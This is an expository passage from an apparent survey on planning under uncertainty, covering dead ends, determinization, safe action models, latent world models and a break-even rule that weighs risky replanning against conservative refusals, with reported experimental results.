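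A dead end is trivially avoidable if the action that leads there could never have reached the goal. A robot that has to deliver a sample will not plan to throw the vial away, even if its model leaves out probabilities. Replanning is risky when an action that can lead to a dead end can also lead to the goal. For example, a robot that replans may heat a vial on a burner that sometimes cracks the glass, even though a slower water bath is available. Blocksworld does not meet the third condition, because the robot can always pick up a dropped block.

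Little and Thiébaux illustrate this with a very small problem. A climber is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. There are three ways to turn this into a classical planning problem:

| Determinization | Cost of climbing down | Cost of calling, then using the ladder | Planner's choice | Chance of survival |
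|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep only the likeliest outcome | 1 | 2 | climb | 60% |
| every outcome becomes an action that costs 1 | 1 | 2 | climb | 60% |
| every outcome becomes an action that costs −ln(its probability) | 0.51 | 0 | call | 100% |

Replanning cannot improve the first two rows, since the only surprise that could trigger it is the fall. The third determinization solves this problem because it looks for the most likely sequence of events instead of the shortest. But it can still lead the planner to choose the worse action. The burner in the FF-Replan example heats a vial 60% of the time, cracks it 10% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. If the robot also had a hotplate that heats a vial 65% of the time and cracks it otherwise, the planner would choose the hotplate for its lower cost (0.43 against 0.51) and deliver 65% of the samples. With the burner, the robot could try again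 whenever nothing happened, and would deliver 86%.

A safe action model might not protect the climber either, because its guarantee covers only deterministic actions. If all the recorded trajectories come from people who reached the ground, climbing down worked every time in the data, so the conservative learner will allow it.

*Triangle-tireworld* extends the climber's choice over a whole journey. The map is a triangle, with the start at one corner and the goal at another. As in the other tyre problems, a flat strands the car unless there is a spare where it has stopped, and the short route passes places without spares. Only the longest route, which goes through the third corner, has a spare at every stop. Each stop on the short route adds risk, so that route is more dangerous on larger maps.

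Hertle, Dornhege and colleagues (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of Classical, FOND and Probabilistic Planning*, ran three kinds of planner on this domain, all with a correct model. One was a classical planner that replanned after surprises. Another, MYND, looked for a plan with a guarantee: from every state the plan can lead to, the goal must still be reachable. The third, PROST, reasoned about probabilities for one second before each step. These are the numbers of runs, out of 100, that ended with a stranded car:

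| Problem | Replanning | Guaranteed plan | Reasoning about probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 86 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 96 | no plan found | 4 |
| 10 | 98 | no plan found | 20 |
| 15 | 99 | no plan found | 10 |

From the eighth problem on, MYND found no plan within 30 minutes, although a safe route always existed. To a user, this would look much like a refusal, but MYND ran out of computing time rather than lacking data. PROST got most cars through on these problems, though without a guarantee.

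Little and Thiébaux's conditions are a good warning sign, but they do not determine which planner will perform better. Pineda and Zilberstein (2017), in *Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning*, point out that Triangle-tireworld meets the conditions, yet a determinization that treats every drive as causing a flat always gives the best policy. In their tests, even the version of FF-Replan that plans only for the most likely outcome reached the goal every time, because the chance of a flat was exactly 50% and the planner happened to break the tie in favour of the flat. Hertle and colleagues used a 20% chance, so the same planning method ignored flats and almost every car was stranded.

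In a household domain from the same study, a robot tidies rooms, and any object it drops on the floor is lost for good. With the all-outcomes determinization, the replanning robot reached a dead end in up to 88 of 100 runs. With the most-likely-outcome determinization, it never did, because the most likely outcome of the risky actions was the accident, so the planner left those actions out. MYND never reached a dead end either, and it took less time than replanning with either determinization on nine of the ten problems, so its guarantee required practically no extra time in this domain.

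Replanning can also do badly without any dead ends, wasting time even though the goal stays within reach. In the third domain of Hertle and colleagues, a satellite photographs parts of the earth and can try again if a picture fails. In bad weather the most likely outcome is no picture, so the planner that considers only the most likely outcome found no proper plan while any target had bad weather. MYND's plans scored better on 18 of 20 problems. In a milder example from *POrTAL* (2025), a robot looks for a cup that is probably on the desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best plan is to check the table on the way to the desk, but FF-Replan goes straight to the desk and has to walk back if the cup is not there.

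### Dead ends that no plan can rule out

The climber and the car each have a route without risk, but some other agents do not. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) call dead ends *avoidable* if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state, and *unavoidable* if every policy carries some risk. If the laboratory has only the burner, dead ends are unavoidable. A planner that requires certainty will then reject every delivery, so "safe" has to mean something weaker than certain success.

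A planner can assign a finite penalty *D* to failure and minimise the expected cost. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while a cheap flight with a connection might not. Missing the concert costs only the ticket price, so the cheap flight is the rational choice.

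For the vial robot, suppose a quick method costs 5 and loses 14% of samples, while a careful one costs 30 and loses 1%. The expected costs are

5 + 0.14*D* and 30 + 0.01*D*,

which are equal when *D* is about 192. The robot should use the quick method for samples worth less than that and the careful one for samples worth more.

Kolobov and colleagues add that the agent should give up, and accept the cost *D*, as soon as continuing would cost at least as much. Without this rule, a state that still offers a small chance of success at high cost could be rated worse than failure itself. Giving up resembles a refusal, but the agent decides to give up by comparing costs, while a planner with a safe action model refuses whenever it lacks proof.

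The other possibility is to treat failure as infinitely bad. On an ascent of Mount Everest, for example, no plan removes the risk of death, so every plan has an infinite expected cost and expected cost cannot be used to compare them. Kolobov and colleagues therefore choose the plans with the highest probability of reaching the goal and, among those, the one with the lowest expected cost. An agent that minimises expected cost makes the same choice if the penalty for failure is finite but high enough.

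In a domain with unavoidable dead ends, the safest plan is the one most likely to succeed, but it can still end in one. To find that plan, an agent needs good probabilities, and a model learned from a few runs in which the hazard never occurred does not have them.

### World models that replan as they go

The same problem appears in robots that learn to predict what their cameras will see. A *latent world model* is a neural network that compresses each image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change that list. A planner tries out many action sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. The robot executes the first part of the sequence, takes a new image and plans again. It repeats this cycle whether or not anything has gone wrong.

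Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, show why this does not protect the robot. In their example, an agent can cross a patch of ice in 10 steps or walk around it in 20, where each step is a chunk of five actions. On the ice, it falls through half the time and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The expected time across the ice is

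0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps,

so the detour is better. The planner tends to cross anyway, for two reasons:

- Training minimises the squared error of a single prediction, and the best single prediction is the average of crossing and falling. This average matches neither outcome, and it does not show a fall.
- The planner measures how close the agent is to the goal, not whether it can still get there. An agent stuck in the ice five steps from the goal can score better than one that is five steps into the detour.

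When the next image shows the fall, the agent is already stuck and a new plan is useless.

Chowdhury and colleagues' planner, CoLaP, keeps the learned model but scores plans differently. It draws eight possible futures for each plan and averages their estimated times to the goal. A second network estimates these times. Training raises its estimate between any two images unless the recorded runs show a quick way from one to the other. The runs contain agents that fall into the ice but none that climb out, so the network learns that the way in is short and the way out very long, without anyone labeling the falls as failures. The estimate has to be asymmetric, because if the way out seemed as short as the way in, a fall would seem to add at most one step.

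CoLaP can also take into account that an agent may observe something useful on the way, such as a switch that shows which of two doors is locked. The table compares it with the original planner on all nine tasks:

| Task | Irreversible outcome | Original planner | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom-Trap | the agent falls through ice | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| TwoRoom-Bridge | the floor gives way at one of two doors | 39.0% | 83.5% |
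| Reacher-Thin | a robot arm breaks | 60.5% | 92.0% |
| Reacher-Hazard | a robot arm breaks | 57.0% | 90.5% |
| TwoRoom-Slip | none | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| TwoRoom-LockedDoor | none | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| PushT-Pit | a block falls into a pit | 37.5% | 13.5% |
| PushT-Pusher | the pusher falls into a pit | 46.0% | 50.5% |
| Cube-Drop | a cube slips into a hole | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 45.4% | 66.8% |

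In the first four tasks, irreversibility explains nearly all of the failures. With the hazards switched off, a planner that predicts only one future succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. With the hazards on, giving it 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans did not make up for the missing information. It gained ten points on the ice task and almost nothing on the other three.

CoLaP did not help with the manipulation tasks at the bottom of the table, where planning fails even without the risk. In PushT-Pit, for example, the planner looks only five steps ahead and can rarely complete the long route around the pit. Pushing the block straight across despite the risk worked more often.

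CoLaP does not need labels, but its training data must include falls through the ice, so some failures have to happen first, as with PELA's stranded cars.

### A break-even rule

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the choice is to irreversible failures. The formulas and numbers here are an illustration, not a finding from the literature. Suppose an agent that acts on an uncertain model fails on a share *p* of its tasks. A share *q* of these failures is irreversible and costs *L* each, and the agent can recover from the others at a cost of *c*. Its expected cost per task is

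*p*[(1 − *q*)*c* + *qL*].

An agent that plans with a safe action model does not fail, but it refuses a share *r* of its tasks. Each refusal incurs a loss *R*, so the expected loss per task is *rR*.

Let *p* = 0.2, *c* = 2, *L* = 1000, *r* = 0.3 and *R* = 10:

| Irreversible share of failures (*q*) | Cost of acting reactively | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 1% | 2.4 | 3 |
| 10% | 20.36 | 3 |

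If every failure is recoverable, the reactive agent is clearly better, even though it fails on every fifth task. If a tenth of the failures are irreversible, it costs almost seven times as much as refusing. The two costs are equal at

*q* = (*rR*/*p* − *c*) / (*L* − *c*) = 13/998 ≈ 1.3%,

or one irreversible failure in about 380 tasks.

An agent would need to observe about 230 failures, none of them irreversible, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1.3% of failures are irreversible. So people will often have to judge *q* from what they know about the equipment, such as whether the heater has an interlock.

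Refusals can also do serious harm. If a patient needs the test result today and the penalty for a refusal is 200 instead of 10, the reactive agent is the better choice as long as fewer than about 30% of its failures are irreversible. If *L* is infinite, as on Everest, any irreversible failure outweighs every refusal, but this is useful advice only if not climbing is acceptable.

The formula treats each failure as a single event, but an agent that replans without correcting its model may fail in the same way several times, which raises *c*. A robot that keeps bursting vials this way will eventually run out of spares, and a failure that was once recoverable will become irreversible.

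An agent can also combine the two approaches, as NOAM does, by planning with its safe model first. If it then compares costs before it takes a risk on the remaining tasks, and *p*′ is the chance of failure on them, the expected cost falls to

*r* × min(*R*, *p*′[(1 − *q*)*c* + *qL*]).

With *p*′ = 0.5, this gives 0.3 when all failures are recoverable and 3 when a tenth are unrecoverable, so the mixed policy is never worse than the better pure policy. NOAM switches to its optimistic model without accounting for how bad a failure would be.

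### Computing power, practice and outside events

Stern and Juba's nano-robots probably lack the computing power to replan, so if their plan stops working, the mission is lost even though nothing has broken. This puts *q* close to 1 in the break-even formula.

Other agents can replan, but replanning has drawbacks. In the tutorial *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux discuss a rover that drives, digs and takes measurements. They list processing power, safety, lost opportunities and dead ends as problems with replanning on board. A rover that stops to replan may miss the time window for a measurement, even if it is in no danger. But they also describe conservative plans as wasteful. A compromise that takes little computation is to check each action's preconditions and stop if they do not hold. This works for a rover on flat ground, but not for an agent that cannot safely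 stop where it is.

Having a safe place to practise affects the choice of approach more than anything else. If the vial robot can first work with vials of water behind a screen, a burst destroys some glass but no real samples. The laboratory could let the robot fail during practice, learn a safe action model from only the successful executions, and use that model for the real work, provided that the samples heat in the same way as water.

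The case for relying on plans guaranteed to be safe is weaker when outside events, such as a technician resealing a vial, can interfere with execution. An agent with a safe model still needs to monitor execution wherever other people are working.

In some settings, outside events make a guaranteed plan impossible, but this hardly matters because mistakes are easy to recover from. *Efficient Parking Search using Shared Fleet Data* (2024) covers drivers looking for a parking space that someone else may take first. Its planner works much like FF-Replan. The paper describes such problems as often "probabilistically uninteresting", in Little and Thiébaux's sense, because driving on to the next street takes little time.

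### Experiments that compare caution with risk

The ideal experiment would give the same tasks and data to a planner with a safe action model and to an agent that acts, monitors and replans, but none seems to have been published. Hertle and colleagues compared guaranteed plans with replanning, but gave every planner the correct model. Tests of learned models usually execute each plan once and count the successes, so they leave out the recovery that the reactive approach depends on.

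The closest comparison comes from Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*. Their learner, OHCAM, chooses its own practice actions. It keeps several versions of the model and prefers actions about which these versions disagree, so it deliberately tries things that may fail. They compared it with Conditional-SAM, the safe learner that Mordoch and colleagues built for actions with conditional effects. Each method learned from 100 actions. Conditional-SAM got its data from an expert planner that sometimes acted at random. These are the shares of test problems that each model solved:

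| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

In Satellite and Maintenance, 100 actions were enough for Conditional-SAM, and its safety guarantee did not reduce performance. In the larger domains, its conditions were still far too strict. These results fairly show how a safe learner performs when data is scarce, but they probably understate what a reactive agent could do, because OHCAM's plans also ran without monitoring or replanning.

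The results do not show that OHCAM is the better choice in every laboratory, because its failures during practice carried no penalty and the success rates do not separate failed plans from problems without a plan. In the worst case for OHCAM, all of its unsolved CityCar problems would be failed plans and all of Conditional-SAM's would be refusals. With the costs from the break-even example, Conditional-SAM's refusals on 90% of the problems would then still cost less than OHCAM's failures on 30% if more than about 2.8% of those failures were irreversible.

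Errors in the records were a bigger problem for the safe learner, Conditional-SAM, than for OHCAM. OHCAM gives a version of the model less weight after one wrong prediction instead of discarding it. In tests with a real robot arm, where perception and execution errors totaled about 5%, OHCAM solved all 15 tasks after 250 practice actions. Conditional-SAM's model yielded no plan for any of the ten tasks with magnetic blocks.

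*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a related choice with language-model agents. The agents searched for a coin in a set of rooms and moved objects around a simulated house. They knew what their actions did but could not see the whole map. A *conservative* agent relied only on facts it had been told or had observed, and planned as far as the next unexplored room. An *aggressive* agent guessed every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when the simulator rejected an action.

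Both kinds of agent solved similar shares of the tasks. In the coin task, the conservative agents had far fewer failed attempts. The aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model, but only if they received accurate statistics about how the rooms were usually connected. Without these, their guesses were mostly wrong and saved few calls. The one exception was in the household tasks, where the language model wrote a formal problem description for a classical planner and the aggressive version had fewer failed attempts as well as fewer calls.

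Huang and colleagues recommend the aggressive strategy for familiar settings where little is at stake and the conservative one for unfamiliar settings where a lot is. They also found that the agents treated the statistics almost as facts, which would be risky if the statistics were wrong. Unlike a safe learner, their conservative agents could safely discover new facts by walking into the next room, so caution led to extra calls instead of refusals.

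When mistakes cannot be corrected, writing a complete plan in advance can work better than acting step by step, the reverse of the usual result. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared language models that wrote a complete plan with models that chose actions one at a time. The best result was 77.5% of the solvable tasks for complete plans and 40.0% for acting step by step. The models were old, such as GPT-4o from 2024, so current models may do much better. The gap arose because an action with an unmet precondition ended the episode, which happened in about two thirds of the episodes with solvable tasks. The agents could have checked the state before acting, and their instructions advised them to do so when unsure, but they checked it only 0.5 times per episode on average, while taking 5.8 actions.
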